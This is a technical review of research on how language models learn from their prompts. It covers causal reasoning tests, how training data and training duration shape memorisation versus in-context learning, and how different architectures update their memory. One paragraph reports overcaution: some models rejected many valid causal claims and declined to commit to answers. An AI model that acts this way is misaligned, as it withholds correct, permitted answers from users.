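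The task was also easier than causal discovery usually is. Links always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the model didn't have to infer their direction, and it was trained on about 3,000 data strings for each system. It learned about the systems through in-weights learning. The prompt supplied only a code name and the facts of the case, so these results don't show that a model can discover a new causal system from its context.

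### Counterfactuals within a prompt

Miller and colleagues did test learning from the prompt. Each prompt lists pairs (x, y) that follow y = βx + noise, with a new slope β for each prompt. The model must then predict what y would have been in a specified pair if x had been different.

Suppose the pairs suggest a slope of 2 and the prompt points to (3, 7). The noise in that pair is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A model that predicted from the slope alone would answer 10.

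A 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer came close to the lowest possible error when the prompt contained enough pairs. Recurrent networks also learned the task but needed more pairs. A network with MLPs but no attention did not improve with more pairs. Miller and colleagues explain this by rewriting the answer as 7 + 2 × (5 − 3), the old y plus the slope times the change in x. A model therefore needs to estimate a slope, as in ordinary in-context regression, and copy one pair from the prompt. The same reduction works for other rules as long as the noise can be recovered exactly from x and y.

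This is a real counterfactual, because the answer keeps the noise of the particular case. But x always causes y in these prompts, and nothing else affects both, so the slope in the observed pairs is also the causal effect. In the hospital's records, the slope is −3. A model that had learned this method would add 3 to the treated patient's score of 7 to account for removing the drug, and answer 10, when the correct answer is 5.

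### Observations and interventions in one prompt

Hidden common causes make the hospital's records misleading. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers on systems with such causes and tested them using Simpson's paradox, an association that appears, vanishes or reverses when a population is split into groups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). Suppose the hospital misjudged severity in a tenth of its treated patients and a tenth of its untreated ones. Treated patients would then average 7.5 and untreated patients 9.5, even though the drug adds 2 points within each severity group.

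Xun built 50 such systems, in which X and Y were negatively correlated but raising X raised Y. The prompt contained a few records from a system, and the model, with 25.7 million weights, had to predict Y for several values of do(X). Xun then checked whether the predictions rose with X (correct), fell (reversed) or barely changed (flat). Each row below shows a separate model, trained the same way but on prompts with that row's type of record.

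| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The reversals in the top row are hard to count as faulty reasoning. Without interventions, the prompt doesn't determine the effect, and in most of the training systems the correlation had the same sign as the effect. An ideal Bayesian trained on the same systems would probably have been misled too.

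The middle row is more informative because those prompts did include interventions. Further tests on that model, with its weights unchanged, show that the observations were the problem. Xun compared results on 37 of the systems, with four interventions in each prompt. The model got 31 right and reversed 1 when the prompt also contained one observation, but got 17 right and reversed 11 when it contained four observations. Replacing the content of the observations with zeros restored most of the correct answers, so the numbers in the observations mattered, not just their format. Adding more interventions without removing the observations didn't help.

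The bottom row looks better than it should because X raised Y in every training system, so a model could learn to answer "up" by default. When Xun tried the models on textbook systems with effects in both directions, about 96% of the predictions for negative effects were still positive. Xun then retrained the models with effects of random sign. On systems like those in training, the interventions-only model recovered about three quarters of the true slope, while the mixed model, which also saw observations, barely responded to X. The difference between the models therefore remained after the correction. Part of it also remained when the models were enlarged to 0.93 billion weights. At that size, the mixed model reversed the effect in 14 of 44 systems and the interventions-only model did so in 3 of 50, although most of the interventions-only model's answers were flat.

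### Familiar names

A further complication is that pretrained language models have learned a great deal about smoking, cancer and vaccines before they receive a prompt. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) measured how much this knowledge contributes to performance on causal benchmarks by replacing variable names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. Its main benchmark was CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that cover all three rungs and state the relevant probabilities.

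| CLadder questions | Models | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 5 with up to 14 billion weights | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | The same 5 | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | The same 5 | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Intervention | 9 with 70 billion or more | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The models evidently get some of their answers about interventions from the names. Replacing the names with placeholders hurt performance most on questions about whether a treatment causes an outcome, and on topics such as vaccines, where most people could guess the answer. On CLadder questions that already used made-up words, placeholders made no difference on average.

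The models were guessing on association even with the original names, so making the questions harder would not have lowered their accuracy. The first row therefore can't show that placeholders don't make questions harder in general, as Yu and Zhou take it to. The placeholders also garbled some questions. For example, in a question about whether drinking coffee makes an alarm ring, "drinking coffee" became "X₂ coffee", while the statistics still referred to people who "drink coffee".

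The nine large models' scores dropped much more on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, from 92% to 62% and from 81% to 63%. But placeholders replaced every noun in those tests, and questions about everyday causes often can't be answered without their nouns.

Most of the models had to answer with a single token, so they had no room to do the arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost less on all three benchmarks (3 points on CLadder interventions). At least one model could also handle unfamiliar names with examples in the prompt. Given five solved problems, Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the placeholder questions right, more than the 64% it scored on the originals without examples. The gain isn't general, since the other small models mostly got worse on the original questions when given examples.

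### Questions that share their words but not their answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similarly worded causal questions that have opposite answers, such as whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no) and whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair is in the training data and the other is in the test set, so a model that gave each test question the answer to its training counterpart would get nearly all of them wrong.

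Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, scored 53% on common causes without finetuning and 52% after finetuning on answers alone. When the training examples also included reasoning steps, it scored 89%, or 90% with a variant that gradually stopped training on those steps. The gains were smaller for chains of causes, where accuracy rose from 61% to 69% with reasoning steps and 76% with the variant.

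Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning steps ground the model's answers in causal structure. Another explanation is that the steps describe the causal structure of the same events that reappear in the test. A training example might state that umbrella sales have no causal path to traffic jams and that adjusting for the monsoon season removes the link between them. The model could have remembered this, which is nearly the answer to the partner question. Scores near 50% after training on answers alone are closer to what guessing would produce than to the far lower scores that matching by similarity would produce. The improvement also came from changes to the weights, so it is weak evidence about learning within a prompt.

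### Causes in a story

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can take causal links from their context when the text states them outright. They turned chains of causes into short stories and asked whether one event caused another. In one story, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. GPT-4o did well when the stories mentioned causes before effects, but much worse when they began with the last event and worked backwards. The drop was larger for longer chains.

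GPT-4o also performed poorly when a story contradicted what it had learned in training. The next table shows its accuracy on stories assembled from real sentences about causes. In the last row, the model listed all the causal links in the story, and a program then followed them to get the answer.

| Method | Story agrees with stored knowledge | Story conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 90.9% | 52.1% |
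| Step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Model lists the links, program answers | 97.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o could therefore extract the links correctly, even from implausible stories, and still give the wrong answer when asked directly about two events. In a related experiment with stories told backwards, Yamin and colleagues gave the model both the story and its own list of links. The list then no longer gave an advantage, perhaps because the story led the model back to its usual shortcut.

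*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap inside a single forward pass. On CLadder questions where the evidence contradicts common sense, a probe trained on the model's activations recovered the answer supported by the evidence about 97% of the time, but the model's own yes or no was right only about half the time. The open models that encoded a word grid but could not use it had much the same problem. A probe's success may come partly from its own training, so the figure from GPT-4o's written lists is more convincing.

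### Why both sets of results can hold

Small models both succeeded and failed, so size doesn't explain the difference. Xun's small models failed once observations and interventions conflicted. The small models that succeeded had easier causal problems, in which the order of the variables revealed the direction of causation and no hidden common cause distorted the data.

Training also gave the models suitable starting odds. Wei and colleagues drew every parent at random, so no candidate was more likely than another before the examples. A language model's training, by contrast, strongly favours the familiar answer to a question about smoking and cancer. Suppose the odds for that answer start at 99 to 1 and the prompt favours the opposite answer by 16 to 1, the same strength of evidence as in the parent calculation. The familiar answer still has a probability of 99/115, or 86%, so a model could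 weigh the evidence correctly and still fail the benchmark.

Prior beliefs can't fully explain why GPT-4o's answers depended on how the question was asked. A learner that used the same beliefs for every question wouldn't list a story's causal links correctly and then deny them when asked directly. Direct questions about two events are common in ordinary text, and a model can usually answer them correctly from stored knowledge, so training does little to teach it to use the story.

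Small models were also trained on the exact combination of skills that the test required. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their model on worked counterfactuals for 58,049 systems, then tested it with questions about the other 1,000. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* describes language models with less helpful training. After finetuning on text about an artificial world, they learned its individual causal mechanisms but had trouble combining them into new chains or applying them to related tasks.

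Reasoning before answering probably narrows the gap, as DeepSeek-R1's results suggest. In *Compositional causal reasoning evaluation in language models*, errors grew with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Most of the other evidence on large models comes from GPT-4o and open models of similar age or strength, so current models may well do better.

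Newer models can also fail because they are too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims on the lowest rung. It also reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55 points below the older GPT-4-Turbo on counterfactuals, mainly because it was too reluctant to commit to an answer. Changing the prompting procedure improved the results without retraining, so low scores like these partly reflect a model's caution.

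## How training data, objectives and duration change the update

Several of the results so far depend on what the model was trained to do. Experiments that train the same small network on different data show that training determines which mechanism the network uses to learn from its prompt. Some networks learn from the prompt for part of training, then go back to relying on their weights.

### Bursty and skewed data

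Words in ordinary text come in bursts. A rare surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again a few lines later. Chan and colleagues studied whether this burstiness matters for in-context learning, using the same handwritten characters as in their tests that separate in-context from in-weights learning. Each training sequence had eight labelled characters and a ninth for the model to label. In bursty sequences, three of the eight were from the ninth character's class and another three shared a different class, so repeating the most common label wouldn't work. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random. Each class kept its label throughout training, so a model could always answer from its weights. The prompt was useful mainly in bursty sequences.

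As the number of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the model became better at learning in context and worse at learning in its weights. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800 had the same effect, probably because each class appeared less often in training. More varied handwriting also favoured in-context learning, which surprised the researchers because it makes characters harder to recognise by either method. The variation evidently hampered memorisation more than it hampered in-context learning.

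Most of these models were good at only one kind of learning. The exception was a model trained on skewed data, in which the frequency of the r-th most common class is proportional to 1/r^α. When α was 1, the model memorised the common classes and still learned new ones from the prompt. With 12,800 classes and this skew, the ten most common make up about 29% of all characters, which gives the model plenty of practice on them, while thousands of rare classes share the rest. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, which may help explain why language models can both memorise and learn from the prompt.

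The role of burstiness in real text is harder to establish. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) suggests that burstiness may correlate with better performance because burstier training sequences contain less distracting material. Duplicated text also raises burstiness and may be harmful. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which studies finetuning on a single real task, reports that the examples in a context must be related but also contrast with one another, or the model may learn to copy their labels indiscriminately.

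### How many tasks it takes

A model trained on a limited set of tasks can learn to recognise those tasks or learn a general method that also works on new ones. Suppose training included only two rules, y = x and y = 3x. A memoriser considers only these two slopes and weighs them by how well they fit the prompt. A general learner uses ridge regression, which allows any slope but favours slopes near zero. The table shows the slope each would estimate from repeated examples with x = 1, if both assume a noise variance of 0.25.

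| Examples | True slope 3: memoriser | True slope 3: general learner | True slope 2.5: memoriser | True slope 2.5: general learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.44 |

The memoriser predicts better on the familiar rule, but on the new one it ends up assigning all its probability to the wrong answer. It still has the lower training loss, because training contains only familiar rules.

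In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sets of rules ranging from a handful to about a million. Each rule had eight inputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 rules, the models behaved like the memoriser and failed on new rules. With many more, their predictions approached those of ridge regression.

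The researchers then trained on more sequences without adding any rules. With up to 16,384 rules, this made the predictions less like ridge regression, as one would expect if longer training helps the model memorise. With 32,768 rules or more, it made them more like ridge regression, although memorising would still have given a lower training loss. Blurred memories of the training rules don't explain this, because the transformer did better on new rules than a memoriser with the best possible amount of blurring.

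The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. It fell when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights. They describe the general solution, ridge regression, as non-Bayesian because an ideal Bayesian who knew the training rules would have kept using them. But ridge regression is also exactly Bayesian under a prior that allows any rule, so the disagreement is about which prior to attribute to the model.

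### Memorised and general solutions in competition

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar competition in sequences of tokens. They trained a two-layer transformer on text from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten possible tokens. Four methods could account for its predictions:

| | Uses token frequencies | Uses transitions between tokens |
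|---|---|---|
| **Memorised** | Find the trained chains with similar frequencies | Find the trained chains with similar transitions |
| **General** | Predict tokens by how often they have occurred | Predict tokens by how often they have followed the current one |

The bottom row uses only the prompt, as in the counting experiments by Edelman and colleagues. A weighted mixture of the four methods reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly. With 64 chains, the model first used general frequencies and then general transitions. After about 1,000 training steps, it slowly began to replace the general method with memorised transitions, which lowered the loss on the training chains but worsened performance on new ones. Park and colleagues predicted this decline from weights fitted using only the training chains, which is good evidence that the change of method caused it.

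Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for which solution wins. It closely resembles the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues, but here N counts training steps instead of examples in the prompt:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is on the training tasks, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and measuring the size of the result. γ and α determine how fast the evidence accumulates. The general solution is simpler, so it has the advantage early in training, but evidence for the memoriser grows until it outweighs the penalty. The two are level when

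N = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. Suppose adding tasks doubles the complexity penalty and halves the memoriser's advantage in loss. The ratio in the brackets is then four times as large, so the switch to memorising takes 16 times as long to arrive. With enough tasks, the model might never switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification and a task of predicting draws from an urn. They fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers on some combinations of task diversity and training time, then used it to predict models' outputs in other combinations. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance in those outputs on average. This is impressive for three adjustable numbers, but the researchers supplied both solutions and tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks. In the urn task, models trained on many tasks were still drifting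 slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, saw no reversal above their threshold even when they trained a small model for two million steps.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

A network's predictions alone can't show whether it has separate mechanisms for memorising and generalising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, 2026) traced the circuits for the Markov chain task by cutting one connection at a time. The general solution used the kind of counting induction circuit that Edelman and colleagues had described.

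The memorised solution used a different circuit. The first layer encodes each pair of adjacent tokens, and the second averages these encodings into one vector. An MLP then combines this vector with the current token to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence generated by another chain, the model's predictions followed the first chain. The vector seemed to encode how probable each trained chain was rather than how often each transition had occurred.

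Two of the rival accounts of in-context learning each describe a real circuit in this kind of network. One circuit weighs stored hypotheses, the other copies what came next, and the same network can use both at different points in training. The memorising circuit also resembles the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues found in language models, but this doesn't establish that those models use the same circuit.

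The number of chains in the training data determined which circuit won:

| Chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises and never forms the induction circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The induction circuit forms, and the network later memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | The network keeps the induction circuit |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the induction circuit forms compared with memorisation. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more of the later training. With 94 chains, some runs formed the induction circuit early and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the explanation with two interventions. Slowing the induction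 circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to be a capacity limit, above which the network can't store and retrieve the chains well enough to benefit from memorising them. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorising grew with the number of chains, and another method gave about 5,000. Having two thresholds could also reconcile the results of Raventós and colleagues with those of Wurgaft and colleagues, since drift towards memorising would stop only above the upper one.

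### Why in-context learning can fade

In-context learning can fade during training even when it already solves the training task. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the character experiments using only bursty sequences, so the answer was always in the prompt. Earlier runs had stopped after 500,000 steps. In runs of up to 50 million steps, in-context learning peaked and then disappeared while the training loss continued to fall, so a developer monitoring only the loss would have missed the change.

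More classes and a moderate skew in their frequencies delayed the decline of in-context learning. Penalising large weights prevented the decline throughout training, although too strong a penalty brought it back. The penalty helped when applied only to the MLPs, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Since earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of what a model memorises, this is some evidence that memorisation displaces in-context learning.

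In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning still depends on the prompt. They studied a network with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose one character had the label 24 throughout training and another had the label 25. A test prompt swaps the two labels and then asks about the first character. A model that learns from the prompt would answer 25. After long training, the network answered 24, as if from memory. But when the label from training was missing from the prompt, it did little better than chance. It had learned to find the remembered label in the prompt and copy it, whichever character it stood next to.

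The researchers call this "context-constrained in-weights learning". It uses almost the same second layer as the induction circuit. The first layer is mainly what changes, as its heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. The shared second layer also seems to help in-context learning emerge. When labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only the prompt could give the answer, a new network was stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training.

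In-context learning eventually gives way to memorization partly because it has to match two different drawings of a character, which is imprecise, while the memorized label is always the same. When the researchers used the same drawing in the prompt and the question, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer.

Neither study tested large language models, which still learn in context after very long training. These models' training data has an enormous number of rare words and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed the decline in small networks. Whether further training would eventually weaken their in-context learning is unknown.

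### Why next-token prediction rewards fast adaptation

A language model incurs a loss at every position, so a learner that needs fewer examples has a lower total loss over the sequence. The regression experiments averaged the loss over all 16 predictions in a prompt. A model that finds the rule after two examples therefore has a much lower average loss than one that needs ten, even if both predict perfectly by the end.

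To see the incentive, suppose the training data consists of sequences of 16 coin flips, half of them all heads and half all tails. The table gives the total loss per sequence in bits.

| Predictor | Loss over 16 flips |
|---|---|
| Always gives heads a probability of one half | 16 bits |
| Tally that starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail | 4.1 bits |
| Memoriser that knows both coins | 1 bit |

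The tally assigns the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 16/17 = 1/17, a loss of log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. For the memoriser, only the first flip is uncertain. If every sequence were all heads, always predicting heads would give zero loss, and learning from the prompt could not improve on it. If the coins instead had every possible bias, there would be no short list to memorise, and the tally would be the best predictor.

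The objective therefore rewards adaptation when sequences vary, and the kind of variation determines whether memorised or general adaptation is better. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Elmoznino and colleagues argue that next-token loss also favours simpler solutions, because minimising the total loss over a sequence means finding a short description of it. But in-context learning can emerge without loss at every position, as it did in the character experiments, where only the last label counted.

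### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues trained language models directly for this kind of updating. The models recommended flights to simulated users over several rounds and had to infer what each user cared about, such as price, from that user's choices. Before this training, most of the models improved little after the first round.

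The researchers then finetuned models to imitate a Bayesian program doing the same task. These models updated much more like the program, and generally did better than models finetuned on the correct answers, even though the program was often wrong in early rounds. When there is almost no evidence about a user, a correct recommendation is partly luck, so a model trained on it may learn to be more confident than the evidence justifies.

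The habit carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping, which weren't in the finetuning data. This transfer is useful but fairly narrow, since both tasks, like the finetuning task, involve inferring preferences from choices. It doesn't establish that the models would also update well about a hidden graph or the effect of an intervention. These results, like those from the teaching sequences for Boolean functions, suggest that a model can learn decisive or well-calibrated updating with practice.

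### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Most people use models that have had further training to follow instructions, often including reinforcement learning. Few controlled studies compare how a model updates on its prompt before and after this training.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version finetuned on instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following flipped labels. Instruction tuning apparently improved the model's use of examples but also strengthened its reliance on the usual meanings of words, and the second effect was larger when the two conflicted.

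Finetuning doesn't always produce this attachment. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues finetuned models on examples whose labels were replaced with arbitrary symbols, so the models couldn't rely on the labels' meanings. The models became much better at following flipped labels, even though their finetuning hadn't included any.

Comparable experiments on reinforcement learning seem to be lacking. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse than GPT-3 at predicting coin flips, but this is a conjecture because the models differ in many other ways. A proper test would give the same examples to one model before and after reinforcement learning and record its log odds after each example. It would also have to separate direct answers from written reasoning, since reinforcement learning may change how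 a model reasons in text without changing what happens in a forward pass.

### The same examples in a prompt and in finetuning

Finetuning a model on a set of examples and putting them in its prompt both give it the same information, but the two methods are hard to compare fairly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one earlier comparison finetuned a different, larger model than the one it prompted, and that test material in others could have appeared in the models' original training data. To avoid such contamination, the study uses artificial languages defined by formal rules.

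The amount of finetuning also matters. In the 2026 study, larger models had no clear advantage after finetuning, possibly because the researchers trained every model until it reached its best performance. Dai and colleagues finetuned with a single step per example, so incomplete training may explain part of the gap they found between finetuning and prompting. Prompting has no training duration to adjust, because the model processes the examples in one forward pass.

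In-context learning and finetuning also differ in what a model can do with the information afterwards. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same made-up facts either in a prompt or as finetuning data. The models were generally better at reversing a stated relation or drawing a simple deduction when the facts were in the prompt. For instance, a model finetuned on a statement that one invented animal is more dangerous than another may fail to conclude that the second is less dangerous. The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model draw such inferences in context and adding them to the finetuning data.

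## How architecture changes the update

Nearly all the networks in the previous sections were transformers, which can access every example in the prompt at every layer. Many newer designs compress earlier input into a fixed-size memory. The rule for updating that memory determines what happens when a new example contradicts an old one.

In matched comparisons, models that keep every example are better at looking things up, and models with a compressed memory are often better at tracking things that change. Hybrids, which mix the two kinds of layer, tend to do well at both. But compression doesn't guarantee better generalisation. In one experiment, transformers that had to summarise their examples before answering generalised no better to unfamiliar queries.

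### What each design stores

All of these designs compute a key k, a value v and a query q at each token, as ordinary attention does. They differ in what they do with the earlier keys and values. The table leaves out some gates and scaling constants.

| Design | Update at token t | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Add kₜ and vₜ to the stored list | Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the shares aᵢ are the softmax of the scores kᵢ · qₜ |
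| State-space layer | Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Sₜqₜ |
| Delta-rule layer | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ | Sₜqₜ |
| Test-time-training layer | Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁) | f(qₜ; Wₜ) |
| MesaNet | Gₜ = γGₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and Hₜ = γHₜ₋₁ + kₜkₜᵀ | Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ |

Softmax attention discards nothing, so its memory grows with the prompt. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one standard attention layer in a model with seven billion weights needs 512 megabytes for a 32,000-token prompt. A delta-rule layer needs about one megabyte, however long the prompt is.

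State-space layers such as Mamba2 keep a single matrix S. At each token, they shrink the existing contents of S by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, then add the product of the token's value and key. A delta-rule layer first retrieves what its memory already returns for the new key, then corrects a fraction β of the error. Released models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use a version with decay, called Gated DeltaNet.

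*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that these updates are all gradient steps on some loss. The loss −v · Sk, which rewards agreement between the value and the memory's output, gives the additive update. The squared error ½|v − Sk|² gives the delta rule. Test-time-training layers generalise this by using a small neural network as the memory. Its weights W change as the model reads, while the model's trained weights stay fixed. Sun and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, and a design called Titans added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

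MesaNet fits a matrix from keys to values by ridge regression over the whole context, instead of taking one step on the latest token. For every query, an iterative solver finds the matrix that minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty Λ on large entries.

These layers fit an implicit predictor by design, but training still determines what the keys and values contain. If the key is the previous token and the value is the current one, the fitted predictor is a record of which token followed which, and the layer is copying.

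### One key with two values

Suppose a prompt pairs a key with +1, later pairs the same key with −1, and then asks for its value. If the key has length one, the matrices reduce to single numbers:

- Additive memory goes from 0 to 1, then back to 0.
- A delta rule with a full step (β = 1) stores 1. The new value is then 2 too low for the memory, so the correction is −2 and the memory returns −1.
- A delta rule with a half step (β = 0.5) stores 0.5. The error is then −1.5, half of which is −0.75, so the memory returns −0.25.
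- Softmax attention without position information gives the two identical keys equal shares and returns their average, 0.

Additive memory and attention give the same answer here for different reasons. Repeating the first pair separates them:

| Design | +1, then −1 | +1, +1, then −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive memory | 0 | 1 |
| Additive memory with a decay of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Delta rule, full step | −1 | −1 |
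| Delta rule, half step | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Softmax attention without positions | 0 | 0.33 |
| MesaNet without decay or penalty | 0 | 0.33 |
| MesaNet with a decay of 0.5, no penalty | −0.33 | −0.14 |

When a key is paired with a new value, the full-step delta rule completely replaces the old one. Additive memory sums the values, so after two pairings with +1 it would return 2, a value the key never had. Attention and MesaNet average the values, unless decay gives more weight to recent evidence.

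The best behaviour depends on why the values conflict. If a program has reassigned a variable, −1 is correct. If the labels are noisy measurements of one quantity, the average is better, and a full-step delta rule discards every measurement except the last. Even a full overwrite changes the answers for other keys only in proportion to their overlap with this one, so it doesn't eliminate a hypothesis.

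Trained models can move between these rows because the decay or step size in many recurrent layers depends on the current token. A model could therefore learn to overwrite in some contexts and accumulate in others. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) proves that a one-layer Mamba learns a variant of online gradient descent, with an error bound comparable to a transformer's. A comparison with S4, an older state-space model, indicates that Mamba needs its input-dependent gates to do this.

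Transformers usually have position information. If a head uses it to score the later example 2 points higher, the shares become 0.12 and 0.88 and the output is −0.76. The output now mostly reflects the later example, but the old example remains in memory and later layers can still read it.

### Storing facts that overlap

A fixed memory has more trouble when keys overlap. Suppose the key (1, 0) with value 1 is followed by the key (0.6, 0.8) with value 0. After the first pair, a memory updated by a full-step delta rule holds (1, 0), which returns 0.6 for the second key. Correcting this error changes the memory to (0.64, −0.48). The second answer is now right, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

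MesaNet with a negligible penalty finds (1, −0.75), which returns both values exactly. It can do this because H records how much the keys overlap. A linear memory of this size generally can't fit a third key with an arbitrary value as well, because its two numbers would have to satisfy three equations. Softmax attention stores the three pairs separately and can retrieve any of them if its scores are sharp enough.

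To compare these layers fairly, von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with the same data, size and surrounding architecture, tuning the learning rate for each. These are the results with about 400 million weights:

| Layer | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples | Translation, 50 examples (BLEU score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 50.0% | 6.0% | 5.9 |
| MesaNet | 39.3% | 6.2% | 3.8 |
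| Gated DeltaNet | 36.0% | 6.2% | 3.0 |
| DeltaNet | 35.2% | 5.1% | 2.5 |
| Mamba2 | 32.2% | 3.4% | 2.6 |

Models that optimised their memory better also had better recall, but keeping every token, as the transformer does, helped much more. With a billion weights, the transformer scored 52.3% on recall and MesaNet 41.8%, while on scrambled words MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. The scores on scrambled words and translation are too low to rank the models with much confidence.

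The average loss did not show that most of the recurrent models predicted early tokens, especially the first 64, better than the transformer and later tokens worse. MesaNet kept its lead past token 512. These early gains complicate the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, because a model that adapts quickly at the start has less room to improve later.

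MesaNet also gives a rough idea of how much optimisation a prompt requires. Its solver normally took 30 steps per query. Reducing the steps equally for every query hurt performance on later tokens most, but stopping the solver once its error was small enough matched the original performance with about nine steps on average. In each layer, only one or two heads needed more steps as the context grew.

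### Copying and tracking change

Attention's advantage at recall also appears in ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion weights, with Olmo Hybrid, a closely matched model in which Gated DeltaNet replaces attention in three quarters of the layers. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words, which means it gave the correct token about 4% more probability, and 0.024 lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared on tokens that completed a long repeated passage.

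In a comparison of three models with a billion weights each, a purely recurrent model and a transformer had about the same average loss late in training. The recurrent model's loss was 0.10–0.20 higher on tokens that completed a repeated run of five, but it did better than the transformer on content words that didn't continue a repetition. This fits the copying view's account of what attention is good for and also shows that much of next-token prediction depends on something else.

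Part of the remainder may be state tracking. When a program runs "a, c = c, a" among many other swaps, a model has to apply the swaps in sequence to find the final value of a. Merrill and colleagues explain that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for sequences of every length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A delta-rule layer can, if it is allowed to subtract up to twice what it has stored. Subtracting a component once sets it to zero, and subtracting it twice reverses its sign. With the key (1, −1)/√2, reversing the sign swaps the two entries of a memory, turning (5, 3) into (3, 5).

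Some problems need both tracking and recall. Suppose a = 3, c = 2 and a list is [0, 1, 0, 1], with positions counted from zero. After a and c swap values, the list entry at position a is 0, but a model that missed the swap would answer 1. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on such problems, the hybrid stayed accurate as the number of swaps and the length of the list grew together, while the transformer and the recurrent network both got worse.

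Li and Merrill found a similar division in the larger models. The hybrid was better at remembering which of two entities had a given attribute, a task on which the transformer fell below chance at some distances. The transformer was better at predicting a closing bracket, where the opening bracket is still in the prompt.

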